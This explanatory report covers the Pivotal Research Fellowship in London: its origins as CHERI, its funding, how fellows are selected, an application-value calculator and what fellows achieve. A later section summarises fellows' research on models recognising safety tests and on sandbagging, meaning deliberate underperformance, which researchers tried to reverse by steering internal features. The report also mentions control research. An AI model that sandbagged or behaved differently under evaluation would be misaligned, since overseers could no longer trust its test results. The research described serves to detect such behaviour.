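# The Pivotal Research Fellowship in London, formerly the CHERI fellowship

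## What is the Pivotal Research Fellowship, and how did a Swiss initiative come to run it?

The Pivotal Research Fellowship is a paid, full-time research programme in London for people who are new to AI safety or AI governance research. Each fellow works on a research project under a mentor, who usually works at another organisation, such as Google DeepMind or the British government's AI Security Institute. The organisation Pivotal Research has run the programme in nine-week rounds since 2024, and twice a year since 2025. It planned for about 25 fellows in the summer 2026 round. The next round starts on 18 January 2027 and lasts about 15 weeks.

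The Pivotal Research Fellowship began in 2021 as a summer programme for students in Switzerland, under another name. It then covered a wider subject, global catastrophic risk, which is the risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as from a severe pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. The most extreme of these risks are existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future.

Most fellows now work in technical AI safety or AI governance. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do. AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use AI, and the part that needs technical tools is called technical AI governance. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* divides the field in much the same way. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker known until recently as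 Open Philanthropy, has funded much of what the rest of this report describes.

A mentored fellowship is something between a course and a first research job. The fellow gets a stipend, a desk and regular meetings with an experienced researcher, and should finish with a paper or a policy brief. These programmes grew up partly because universities offered so few places to learn this kind of research. The Long-Term Future Fund is a charitable fund concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. In its grant report *May 2021* (2021), fund manager Adam Gleave wrote that only one academic lab, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, had a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. He also treated mentorship as a major bottleneck on the field's growth.

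Pivotal's fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office where they sit alongside other AI safety researchers and eat together on weekdays. LASR Labs, a 13-week technical programme for small teams, also runs out of LISA, according to Larkin (2026) in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*.

### A summer programme for Swiss students

Naomi Nederlof started the programme at EA Geneva, a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave her $34,064 to run six weeks of research on global catastrophic risks for up to ten students. The programme became the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland.

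Ozzie Gooen, who assessed the application for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought the organising side was safe enough because EA Geneva had run events without trouble and the programme was small. He was more worried about finding suitable students, since similar summer programmes elsewhere accepted applicants from any country and he could not tell how many promising people at Swiss universities would not go to one of those instead. He decided in favour because there was a shortage of places. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had run a summer programme that he thought was good but too small, and it was not running in 2021.

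He turned out to be right about the shortage. The fund's next report, *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, describes a second grant of $11,094 for four extra students whom other programmes had referred to CHERI after running out of room. CHERI had told the four that it could take them but might not be able to pay them. Asya Bergal, who wrote up the grant, was unsure how good such a new programme would be, but she thought it would be bad for the group if some students received a stipend and others didn't. CHERI first targeted students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad, but seems to have admitted applicants from elsewhere in Europe once it saw the demand.

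The initiative's purpose was broad. According to the EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*, an entry on the movement's main discussion site, CHERI wanted students, researchers and professors to produce useful work on reducing global catastrophic risks, and offered them skills, knowledge and a network. The range of topics was just as wide. The EA Forum's *Pivotal Research* collects posts connected with the organisation, and those from 2021 to 2023 deal with:

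- what economists can contribute to preventing pandemics
- the ethics of aligning AI with human values
- how institutions make decisions
- the governance of outer space
- the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully before settling its long-term future

A second summer followed in 2022 and a third in 2023. For the third, CHERI (2023) invited fellows to spend eight weeks in Geneva, one of the two main seats of the United Nations. It especially hoped for people interested in governance, because it had close ties to policy organisations there, but it still welcomed technical projects. By this time Nederlof was CHERI's executive director and also assessed community-building grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Naomi Nederlof*).

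### The move to London

In April 2024 CHERI renamed itself Pivotal Research and announced that its fourth fellowship would take place in London. Pivotal Research (2024) explained that the old name no longer fitted because the organisation's work had spread beyond Switzerland. Nederlof became an adviser, and Tobias Häberli and Tilman Räuker took over as co-directors. Häberli had been CHERI's programme director, and Räuker had managed technical research at ERA, a similar fellowship in Cambridge.

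A reader of the announcement asked why the fellowship was leaving Switzerland. He wrote that London had more mentors and more people in the field, but that it also already had more programmes of this kind, while mainland Europe had few. Pivotal largely agreed. It replied that only the fellowship had moved, not the whole organisation, and that the main reason was the small size of Switzerland's network of people working on catastrophic risks. It had also learned from working outside the established centres that a fellowship is a poor way to build a new one, because the programme runs for a few weeks a year and there is little to keep people in the city afterwards.

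Gooen had noticed something similar three years earlier, in 2021. He wrote that EA Geneva had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to the field, but that they typically left, largely because the organisations they wanted to work for were elsewhere. He still hoped the summer format might spread to other cities with an active effective altruism scene. Pivotal in effect replied that, in Switzerland at least, the format had not worked well enough to justify staying.

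London's advantage was the company of other researchers, especially at LISA. Access to mentors played little part in the decision, because Pivotal Research expected mentors and fellows to meet mostly online wherever the fellowship was.

### Two rounds a year and a narrower subject

The 2024 London fellowship still covered technical AI safety, AI governance, and biosecurity with pandemic preparedness. It had 15 fellows, one more than the number of places that the two 2021 grants would have covered. That November, in its call for a fifth round, Pivotal Research (2024) announced two cohorts for 2025, one starting in February and one in the summer. The first would run until April, which is hard to combine with a university term, and the call referred to early-career researchers, whereas CHERI's first programme had been for students.

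The fellowship narrowed its focus during 2025. The call for the February round still listed biosecurity as a separate field. Pivotal Research's *Applications Open* (2025), the call for the summer round, listed technical AI safety, AI governance and policy, technical AI governance, and "AI-Bio", which is research on how AI changes biological risks and the defences against them. It also introduced the mentor-first model, in which applicants apply to particular mentors. Fellows' interests had probably shifted towards AI already, since the posts from summer 2024 in the EA Forum collection discuss whether the US government will control the first human-level AI and how countries might share the wealth that AI creates.

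Pivotal Research's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* advertised the seventh cohort as a fellowship in AI safety, dropping the longer list from the headline. Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* gives the cohort's dates as February to April 2026. The eighth cohort followed that summer.

| Round | Dates | Length | Place | Subject as advertised |
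|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 3 July to 27 August 2023 | 8 weeks | Geneva | Global catastrophic risks, especially governance |
| Fourth | 1 July to 30 August 2024 | 9 weeks | London | Technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
| Fifth | 3 February to 4 April 2025 | 9 weeks | London | AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity |
| Sixth | 30 June to 29 August 2025 | 9 weeks | London | Technical AI safety, AI governance and policy, technical AI governance, AI-Bio |
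| Seventh | 9 February to 10 April 2026 | 9 weeks | London | AI safety and governance |
| Eighth | 29 June to 28 August 2026 | 9 weeks | London | AI safety, including governance and AI-Bio |
| Ninth | From 18 January 2027 | About 15 weeks | London | AI safety |

### Who has paid for it

The Long-Term Future Fund's two grants for the first summer came to about $45,000. Open Philanthropy began supporting the organisation in May 2023, and in 2024 it recommended CHF 354,860 (about $395,600) for the summer fellowship.

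The 2021 grants work out at roughly $3,200 for each of 14 places. The 2024 grant works out at about $26,400 for each of that summer's 15 fellows, if all of it went to them. Other donors may have contributed, so the true cost per fellow may differ. The programmes are also hard to compare, because the first ran for six weeks in Switzerland and the second for nine weeks in London with a staff of research managers.

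In November 2024, the month applications for the first winter round closed, Open Philanthropy recommended a further £663,000 for "fellowship programs". The grant later rose to £686,000, or about $866,000, in an update that Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* dates to May 2025. Good Ventures is the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy mainly directed. The grant's description does not specify which cohorts it covers, so any cost per place would be a guess.

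### Biosecurity comes back as its own programme

Pivotal trimmed biology from its main fellowship in 2025 and created a separate one for it a year later. The first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship ran at LISA from 3 August to 2 October 2026, overlapping with the eighth AI cohort for most of August. Pivotal planned for at least 20 fellows, close to the size of the AI cohort, and used the same nine-week format with outside mentors and in-house research managers (Pivotal Research, 2026). The mentors came from specialist groups such as Blueprint Biosecurity and SecureBio. The fellowship was open to people with no background in biology, and it sought "operators" as well as researchers because Pivotal considered much of the work in this field practical.

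Pivotal distinguishes biodefence from biosecurity in general. Biosecurity often focuses on prevention, through safer laboratories or controls on who can obtain dangerous pathogens. Biodefence covers what protects people if prevention fails.

The case for the programme starts from the claim that the gravest biological threats are engineered. Natural diseases evolve to spread, not to kill everyone, and humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a biosecurity specialist at Coefficient Giving, attributes more than 99% of existential biological risk to engineered threats. People who wanted to cause such a disaster have mostly lacked the skill, and Pivotal argues that AI now provides it. One of its examples is a trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which people with access to the model Claude Opus 4 wrote better plans for acquiring a bioweapon than people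 with only the internet, with a measured improvement of about two and a half times.

Pivotal then argues that prevention alone is not enough, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Defences are also slow to build. Someone with AI help might design a pathogen in weeks, whereas getting respirators to a country's critical workers takes months and fitting buildings with air filtration takes years.

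The problem looks soluble because pathogens can vary almost without limit but can enter the body in only a few ways: people breathe them in, swallow them or take them in through the skin. A good respirator works whichever virus is in the air. Pivotal therefore favours protective equipment, buildings with cleaner air, detection that does not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, and fast development of drugs and vaccines. By the estimates Pivotal relies on, only about 160 people work full-time on existential biological risk, and possibly fewer than 30 on these defences. If that is right, one cohort of 20 could enlarge the smaller group by more than half, provided they all stayed in it.

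The argument's weak point is its evidence for how large the danger is and when it will arrive. Much of that evidence consists of estimates by individual specialists, and Pivotal drew heavily on the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, which under its former name had been a major funder of Pivotal's fellowships. A trial that scores written plans also doesn't show how many of the planners could have carried them out. Pivotal concedes that AI may help defenders before it gives attackers much help, which would make the matter less urgent than Pivotal claims. It is also unsure whether such a small field can keep supplying mentors.

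There was also a practical argument for a separate programme. *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* argues in general terms that a mentorship programme devoted to biosecurity builds stronger networks and more expertise, though adding a biosecurity track to an existing programme takes less effort. Pivotal has now tried both, and the main fellowship still includes AI-Bio.

### The longer round of January 2027

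The ninth AI cohort will be the first since the move to London to depart from the nine-week format. Pivotal has announced about 15 weeks of funded, full-time research, again in London, which makes the core programme two-thirds longer. Counted from Monday 18 January, the programme runs to the end of April.

Pivotal probably lengthened the fellowship from nine weeks to 15 because most fellows were already continuing past nine. It offers extensions that give fellows funding, mentorship and a desk to continue their projects after the core programme. Before the seventh cohort, Pivotal reported that about 70% of recent fellows had done this, some for as long as six months. By spring 2026, it put the acceptance rate for extensions in its latest AI safety cohort at about 90%. With 15 weeks guaranteed from the start, a fellow and mentor can choose a bigger project without waiting to hear about an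 extension. This explanation is an inference from Pivotal's figures, not Pivotal's own account of the change.

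## How does the fellowship work, and who gets in?

The summer 2026 round, which Pivotal labels 2026 Q3, is the last nine-week round before the format changes. Applications closed on 3 May, Pivotal promised decisions by 22 May, and the fellowship began at LISA on 29 June. Around 3% of applicants typically get a place.

### Applying to a mentor

Until early 2025, Pivotal admitted fellows first and found them mentors later. It reversed the order for the summer 2025 round and explained the change in its call for applications, *2025 q3 pivotal research fellowship applications open*. Under the new mentor-first model, Pivotal publishes a list of researchers, and applicants apply to one or more of them. Pivotal wanted mentors who knew their field deeply, were working on open questions themselves, and had a specific line of research a newcomer could contribute to.

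The main reason was to have well-defined projects from the first day. A mentor who has offered a topic has already thought about which contributions to it would be useful. In a nine-week programme, a fellow who spends three weeks finding a workable question has lost a third of the time.

The model works less well for people who have only a general interest in the field, or whose own idea no listed mentor shares. Pivotal still let people apply to be matched, but said that matching was no longer its main focus and suggested that they also apply to ERA.

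The latest list to give research topics alongside names is from November 2025, when Pivotal Research advertised the seventh cohort. It had 20 entries, with more to come, including these six:

| Mentor | Institution | Research area |
|---|---|---|
| Joshua Engels and Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | Interpretability: working out what happens inside an AI model |
| Tyler Tracy | Redwood Research | Control: testing safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its users |
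| Peter Peneder and Jasper Götting | SecureBio | New tests of AI models' biological capabilities |
| Erich Grunewald | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | How well US export controls work |
| Jonathan Happel | TamperSec | Governing AI through the hardware it runs on |
| Ben Bucknall | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Ways to guarantee that a model is the one its provider claims |

Nearly half of the 20 entries were about policy or technical governance, and only one was about AI-Bio. A few were further from the usual topics. Elliott Thornley of MIT offered decision theory, and Lucius Caviola offered a project on the place of digital minds in society.

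For summer 2026, Opportunities for Youth's *PivotalResearch Fellowship 2026 in London* (2026) names Jide Alaga of Google DeepMind, Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, and Cozmin Ududec, who leads the science of evaluation at the AI Security Institute. Götting returned for SecureBio, this time with Samira Nedungadi.

### From the form to the offer

Anyone aged 18 or over can apply. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) lists first-year undergraduates, people with PhDs, and experienced professionals without university degrees among past fellows. An earlier call mentioned a software engineer with 20 years of experience. These examples show a wide range of backgrounds, but not which are typical. Pivotal advises that a strong match with one mentor can often count for more than general background.

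The selection had five steps in summer 2026:

1. A general written form, which Pivotal expected to take most people less than an hour.
2. A separate section for each mentor, at 15 to 30 minutes each.
3. A recorded video interview of under ten minutes, for shortlisted candidates only.
4. A work task specific to the mentor, taking one to three hours.
5. A personal interview of 30 to 45 minutes with Pivotal staff or the mentor.

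The times for the last three steps come from Opportunities for Youth, a website that lists fellowships and scholarships. Someone who applied to one mentor and completed every step would therefore spend roughly three to five and a half hours. Most applicants would spend much less because they would not reach the work task. Pivotal had shortened the written part since the previous round, when a mentor's section could take up to 90 minutes.

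Applicants could also get advice before the deadline at *Inside Pivotal*, an online session from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety. Pivotal co-director Tilman Räuker was to explain what the fellowship looks for in applicants and research proposals.

Pivotal usually accepts about 3% of applicants, and in November 2025 it estimated 3.5%. With a cohort of about 25, those rates imply roughly 700 to 830 applicants per round. Applicants probably favour a few well-known mentors, which would make the odds worse than 3% with those mentors and better with others.

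### The nine weeks and after

Each fellow meets weekly with a mentor, who comments on methods and results and gives direction. The fellow also meets weekly with a research manager, a member of Pivotal's staff who helps the fellow narrow the project, get past obstacles and plan a career. Over nine weeks, a fellow has only about nine meetings with the mentor, although Pivotal has also promised feedback between meetings. The research manager is there partly to keep the fellow from losing a week to a problem the mentor hasn't heard about yet.

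Fellows spend the rest of the week on research, alongside peers working on related problems, and attend some workshops and question sessions with established researchers. Pivotal expects fellows to be in London and allows remote participation only in exceptional circumstances.

Fellows usually produce a paper or a policy brief, though some write blog posts or use other formats. Most papers and reports are 10 to 20 pages long. Fellows keep ownership of what they produce.

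Häberli and colleagues set out the money for summer 2026:

| Support | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stipend, Fellow | £6,000 |
| Stipend, Senior Fellow | £8,000 |
| Housing, for fellows from outside London | £2,000 |
| Travel to London | Covered |
| Meals | Lunch and dinner on weekdays |
| Computing power for research | Covered |

Pivotal pays Fellows a stipend of about £667 a week and Senior Fellows about £889, plus about £222 a week for housing. In the previous round, it also budgeted at least £2,500 per fellow for computing power. Pay has risen quickly since summer 2025, when there was a single stipend of £5,000.

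After the nine-week core programme, a fellow with a strong project can apply for an extension of up to six months, which can bring the total to about eight months.

The round starting in January 2027 moves part of that time into the core programme, which grows to about 15 weeks. With weekly meetings, a fellow would see the mentor about 15 times before needing an extension. If Pivotal also keeps weekly pay the same, the stipends would be about £10,000 and £13,300.

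### Is it worth applying?

A 3% chance can look like a reason not to bother. Pivotal thinks this puts off good candidates, and in November 2025 it published a calculator to help people decide. The calculator treats an application as a bet and works out its expected value, which is the average gain or loss if someone could make the same bet many times:

**Expected value = P × (financial value + intangible value − counterfactual value) + information value − application cost**

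P is the applicant's chance of getting in. The financial value is the stipend plus about £1,500 for travel, housing and meals. The intangible value is what the applicant would pay for the mentorship, the contacts and the chance to do some good. The counterfactual value is what the applicant would earn or gain by doing something else in those weeks. The information value is the worth of what the applicant learns from applying, which Pivotal sets at £10. The application cost is the hours spent applying multiplied by what an hour is worth to the applicant.

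Pivotal gives two invented examples. An undergraduate values an hour at £20, needs four hours to apply, and rates the chance of success at 2%. The alternative is £3,000 of part-time work, and the intangible value is £8,000:

0.02 × (£7,500 + £8,000 − £3,000) + £10 − £80 = £180

The undergraduate should apply, despite expecting to do worse than the average candidate.

The other example is a professional early in a career, with a 10% chance. An hour is worth £60, the application takes three hours, the current job would pay £16,000 over the same period, and the intangible value is £10,000:

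0.10 × (£7,500 + £10,000 − £16,000) + £10 − £180 = −£20

The professional is five times as likely as the undergraduate to get in, but still shouldn't apply for an ordinary Fellow's place. The professional should apply if the application takes two hours or if the place is a Senior Fellow's. Pivotal gave the inputs and these conclusions, and the other figures below follow from its formula.

| Case | Expected value | Break-even chance of success | Break-even intangible value |
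|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, 4 hours | +£180 | 0.6% | None needed |
| Professional as Fellow, 3 hours | −£20 | 11% | £10,200 |
| Professional as Fellow, 2 hours | +£40 | 7% | £9,600 |
| Professional as Senior Fellow, 3 hours | +£180 | 5% | £8,200 |

Even if the contacts, mentorship and good done were worth nothing, the undergraduate would still be £20 better off applying, because the fellowship pays more than the part-time work.

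Whether the professional should apply depends almost entirely on the intangible value, which Pivotal admits is very hard to estimate. For a three-hour application for a Fellow's place, an intangible value of £5,000 gives a loss of £520, and £15,000 gives a gain of £480. At £8,500 or below, the professional would be no better off by accepting a place, so applying wouldn't be worthwhile whatever the chance of success. Pivotal suggests that someone who thinks AI safety is the world's most pressing problem might reasonably value the chance to contribute at tens of thousands of pounds, in which case the salary and the hours hardly matter. The calculator is therefore less useful to professionals facing a hard decision than to people with little to lose, most of whom didn't need persuading.

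The estimate of two to four hours covers only the written application. A shortlisted professional would spend another one and a half to four hours on the later steps, worth roughly £100 to £235. Suppose Pivotal shortlists three candidates for every place. A professional with a 10% chance of a place then has a 30% chance of being shortlisted, so the later steps reduce the expected value of applying by £30 to £70. That would remove most or all of the £40 gain in the two-hour case.

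The longer programme can also cost fellows more in lost pay. In the professional's example, the job pays £8,500 more than the fellowship over nine weeks, and would pay about £14,200 more over 15 weeks at the same weekly rates. The January 2027 round may therefore be harder for people with good salaries to justify, unless they expect to gain much more from the extra six weeks.

### What a sceptical applicant objected

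A reader replied that they were one of the demotivated people Pivotal had in mind, and listed their objections. Pivotal answered several of these in the comments.

The commenter's most damaging point was that applicants' chances are probably very uneven. If Pivotal admits only exceptional people, and has more exceptional applicants than places, a minority have a good chance and the rest have almost none. Pivotal had already told applicants that they were not random draws from the pool and should compare themselves with past fellows. It replied that, at a rough guess, acceptance rates across the field had stayed about level for two years because programmes had grown along with interest (its own places rose from 15 in 2024 to 38 in 2025). It thought the very best applicants had probably become stronger but the minimum standard for admission had hardly changed.

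That reply is about whether the competition has become harder over time, so it doesn't answer the objection. To see how much the unevenness could matter, suppose one applicant in ten has a 30% chance. For the average to be 3.5%, the other nine must each have a chance of about 0.6%, which is the undergraduate's break-even point. Most people in the undergraduate's position would then gain nothing by applying, and an applicant who guessed "a bit below average, so 2%" would be too high by a factor of more than three.

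Pivotal's recruiting suggests that it finds outstanding candidates scarce. Although it already had far more applicants than places, in 2026 it offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a person it then accepted, ten times the reward a year earlier.

The commenter also questioned Pivotal's examples, which value an hour of an applicant's time at something like a wage. The commenter argued that many people trying to enter the field already send out as many applications as they can manage, so applying to Pivotal means giving up an application somewhere else. Pivotal replied that applicants can account for this by placing a higher value on their time, and that the fellowship itself matters far more because it takes over a hundred times as many hours as the application.

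Pivotal's algebra is right, but the value of an applicant's hour would have to be much higher than its examples suggest. Larkin cites an estimate that selective full-time programmes accept about 3–10% of applicants. If the undergraduate had a 5% chance at a programme as valuable as Pivotal's, a four-hour application would be worth £625, or about £156 an hour. At that hourly value, the Pivotal application is worth less than the time it takes. The objection therefore holds for people who have no time or energy left for another application, but it has little force for someone with a free Sunday, who can apply to both.

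A related complaint was that the calculator counts contacts and experience from the fellowship but only income from the alternative. Pivotal agreed and said it might add a note. The correction is easy to make and can be large. If the professional's current job also offers useful experience worth £2,000, the expected value of applying falls by £200.

The altruistic part of the intangible value has another problem, which neither side raised. The number of places is fixed, so an applicant who gets in displaces somebody who would also have done useful research. The benefit to the world is the difference in value between their work, which may be far smaller than the full value of the successful applicant's work. Pivotal notes that each application slightly lowers everyone else's chances, but it doesn't apply this point to the good that a fellow does.

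The commenter's argument about information was less convincing. They argued that people learn less from an application with little chance of success, because most rejections come without feedback, whereas interviews are informative. This may well be true, but Pivotal had valued the information at only £10, so removing it would lower the undergraduate's result from £180 to £170.

Finally, the commenter pointed out that rejections are demoralising. Pivotal agreed, and again proposed to include this in the price of time. An unemployed person who hates applying might value an hour at £200, and someone who enjoys it at £5. At £200 an hour, the undergraduate's gain of £180 becomes a loss of £540. But an hourly price is an odd way to measure disappointment, which comes after the result and doesn't depend on how long the form took. If the cost of a rejection is counted separately, the undergraduate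 should stop applying once it exceeds about £184, and the professional in the two-hour case once it exceeds about £44. For someone who has already had several rejections that season, the cost of another could easily be higher than that.

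## What is known about what fellows achieve?

Most of the public information about what fellows do afterwards comes from Pivotal, usually in posts inviting applications. In April 2026, Häberli and colleagues counted 129 alumni over seven cohorts. They named nine places where alumni had gone to work, including the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Others had started doctorates at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL in Lausanne and Max Planck. A handful had founded organisations, including PRISM Evals, Catalyze Impact and Moirai.

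Pivotal doesn't give the number of alumni at each place, so the list provides only a minimum. If each of the nine employers, four doctoral institutions and three new organisations accounts for one person, that makes 16 people, or 12% of alumni. The true share is probably a good deal higher. Some entries are further training rather than permanent jobs. Anthropic's Fellowship is one, and a 2024 fellow whom Pivotal quoted was about to join GovAI as a Winter Fellow.

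The total of 129 also includes people who attended CHERI's three summers, when the programme was rather different and covered global catastrophic risk in general. There were roughly 50 of them, if Pivotal had about 25 fellows in early 2026 in addition to its 15 fellows in 2024 and 38 places in 2025. The early 2026 cohort had finished only ten days before Häberli and colleagues published their figures, which is too soon to know where most of its members would end up.

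### How fellows rate the programme

Fellows gave the programme 8.8 out of 10 for quality and 9.1 for how likely they were to recommend it to a peer. Pivotal also reports a net promoter score of 64. This score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 when asked how likely they are to recommend something, on a scale from 0 to 10, minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. At least 64% of those who replied therefore gave a 9 or a 10.

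The ratings were higher after the 2024 round. Pivotal's *2025 Q1 Pivotal Research Fellowship (Technical & Policy)* (2024) gives 9.17 for overall value, 9.33 for recommendation and a net promoter score of 88. The fall from 88 to 64 may mean little, because there were only 15 fellows in 2024. Some of them apparently didn't reply, since 15 whole-number answers can't average 9.17 or produce a score of 88. In a group of 12, one fellow answering 8 instead of 9 lowers the score by about eight points. Pivotal also doesn't specify which cohorts the 2026 ratings cover.

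Häberli and colleagues warn against taking the ratings too seriously, because satisfaction scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact.

Pivotal promised to publish a fuller retrospective on the 2024 round within weeks of November 2024, but it doesn't seem to have done so. None appears among the posts tagged with Pivotal's name on the discussion site LessWrong, which run to July 2025, or among co-director Tobias Häberli's recent posts as of November 2026.

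A fellow from the early 2025 round describes the programme in more detail in *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*. The fellow had a legal background and wanted to study the liability of AI companies in the UK. Three or four suitable mentors were unavailable, and the fellow found one only near the start of the programme (Pivotal has since changed to the mentor-first model). The fellow spent the first three weeks narrowing the question and the next three writing drafts and sending them to other fellows and outside experts, then finished a paper in the last three.

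Most of the cohort finished their projects after the fellowship ended, according to the same account. The author thought that completing the research mattered less than learning from feedback and meeting people, since experts were more willing to talk to someone who could say "I'm a Pivotal fellow". The author mainly regretted not applying for more positions during the nine weeks, having wrongly assumed that applications should wait for a finished paper. This is one person's view, written in about two hours, but it suggests that counting the papers finished by the last day would miss much of what fellows gain.

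### How many fellows continue

Extensions might seem a firmer measure than satisfaction. Three figures are in circulation, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Source | Figure | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal Research, November 2025 | 70% | Recent fellows |
| Harvard FAS Career Services, notice for the same round | 70% | Fellows in the latest cohort who applied for an extension |
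| Häberli and colleagues, April 2026 | About 90% | Applications for an extension in the latest cohort |

If 70% of all fellows continue, that is 14 people in a cohort of 20. If 70% of applicants succeed and only half the cohort applies, seven people continue. Both versions of the 70% figure can be true of the same cohort only if every fellow applied.

That could have happened, but more likely somebody shortened "70% of fellows who applied" to "70% of fellows". Granted AI, a website that lists grants, also gives 70% and 90% as shares of those who applied, though this is weak support because the site only repeats what it attributes to Pivotal. If the percentages cover only fellows who applied, it isn't certain that most fellows continued, and there is less reason to think that Pivotal lengthened the 2027 round because most did. The success rate rose from 70% to 90%, but the number of fellows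 who continued could still have fallen if fewer applied.

Extensions quickly became routine. In March 2025, Pivotal offered only to "explore" them for particularly strong projects, in *Applications open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship*. About a year later, nine in ten extension applications succeeded. The high rate may reflect good projects, but because Pivotal decides who gets an extension, it may also reflect how much money Pivotal had. Getting an extension is also poor evidence of which projects are good, since almost every applicant gets one.

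### From project to publication

Some of the research can be judged on its own merits. Jord Nguyen worked on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. This matters because a model that can detect a safety test could behave well during it and differently afterwards.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues studied Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). They used linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in the numbers inside a model as it processes text. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. They also correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model already represents these evaluations as artificial.

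A probe can show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model acts on it. Test prompts may also differ in style from what ordinary users write, and a probe could be detecting only that difference. The finding is still a practical warning to people who design safety tests, because a model could in principle use the same information.

The group also tried to expose sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* (2025), a post describing the experiment, attributes Nguyen's contribution to the Pivotal fellowship and acknowledges Pivotal for computing power. The group gave Llama 1,000 questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model answered 58.6% correctly under normal instructions and 15.6% when instructed to sandbag. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model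 must have been avoiding right answers it knew.

The researchers then tried to undo the sandbagging from inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features" and lets researchers strengthen or weaken each one. They chose 15 features by hand, including one with a label about misrepresenting true capability for strategic advantage. They measured success with this formula:

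**Recovery rate = (accuracy after steering − sandbagging accuracy) ÷ (true accuracy − sandbagging accuracy)**

A rate of 1 means the model is back to its normal score, and a rate of 0 means the steering did nothing. Steering that recovered half of the lost performance, for instance, would raise accuracy from 15.6% to 37.1%.

Some features connected with tests or sandbagging did better than unrelated ones, but a feature for Japanese emoticons also worked, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They had expected features for giving the best possible performance or being truthful to help, but these had no significant effect. Earlier studies had recovered more performance by adding random noise to a model. Even a plain sentence telling the model that it was in real use, not a test, worked, though the researchers doubted that this would fool a model competent at sandbagging.

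A reader asked how steering in a random direction at the same point in the model would compare. Without that control, it is hard to know whether the features helped because of what they represent or whether any disturbance would have helped. The researchers called their results ambiguous. They also cautioned that a model told to sandbag may not resemble one that does so on its own. The later paper's abstract has a stronger conclusion, that steering can "partially uncover sandbagging".

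The post appeared on 15 April 2025, 11 days after the early 2025 round ended, and the paper followed in July. This timing fits the former fellow's remark that most projects finish after the programme. ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, also listed the paper that year.

The most popular post under Pivotal's tag on LessWrong is about governance. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* had 211 points from readers within about three weeks, compared with 35 for the post on sandbagging. It analyses nine Chinese-language reactions, from mainstream news, forums, videos and blogs, to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. The post proposes that patterns of censorship could provide evidence of what the Chinese government thinks about a race to build superhuman AI. This evidence would be indirect, because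 censors may have other reasons to remove a post or leave it alone.

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, the day before the early 2025 round ended, so the post can't have been any fellow's original nine-week project. The tag links the post to Pivotal but doesn't show how much the fellowship contributed.

By July 2025 the tag covered six pieces of research, including two from that summer on monitoring AI systems. The two London rounds finished by then had about 30 fellows in total. Six is surely an undercount, because someone has to add the tag to each post, and policy briefs often go straight to the officials who need them.

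### The 2022 survey

The fullest study of fellows' own experience is a survey from CHERI's second summer, which CHERI ran jointly with SERI at Stanford and CERI in Cambridge (now ERA). All three programmes paid people to spend a summer researching existential risk with a mentor.

| Programme | Length | Applications | Fellows | Share admitted | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI | 8 weeks | About 80 | 21 | 26% | CHF 6,000 |
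| SERI | 10 weeks | About 325 | 33 | 10% | $7,500 |
| CERI | 10 weeks | About 650 | 24 | 4% | £5,600 |

Fellows received three questionnaires, at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one and 50 answered the last. To stay anonymous, each fellow made up a code to enter on every questionnaire. Many skipped a questionnaire or didn't reproduce their code, so the organisers could match the first and last questionnaires of only 25 fellows, about a third of the total. The evidence about how individuals changed comes from these 25.

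The organisers asked fellows how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average answer was about 0.8 at the start and didn't rise. This may be partly because most people who apply for such a programme have already made up their minds, which leaves little room for an increase. If so, the programmes helped people who already planned to do this work and persuaded few others to take it up.

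In the questionnaires, fellows' average comfort with taking on a research project of at least a year also stayed about the same. Many became slightly more comfortable, but a few became much less comfortable. Their comfort with starting an organisation or running a major event rose more, although the programmes didn't teach them to do either.

Yet fellows named learning to do research as one of the most valuable parts of the summer. They rated their gain in skill at 5.7 out of 10, where 5 meant a gain equal to that from an academic internship of the same length. They may have improved but also discovered how hard research is, which would leave their confidence unchanged. Or they may have wanted to believe that the summer had been worthwhile. Self-ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, and some fellows may never have done such an internship.

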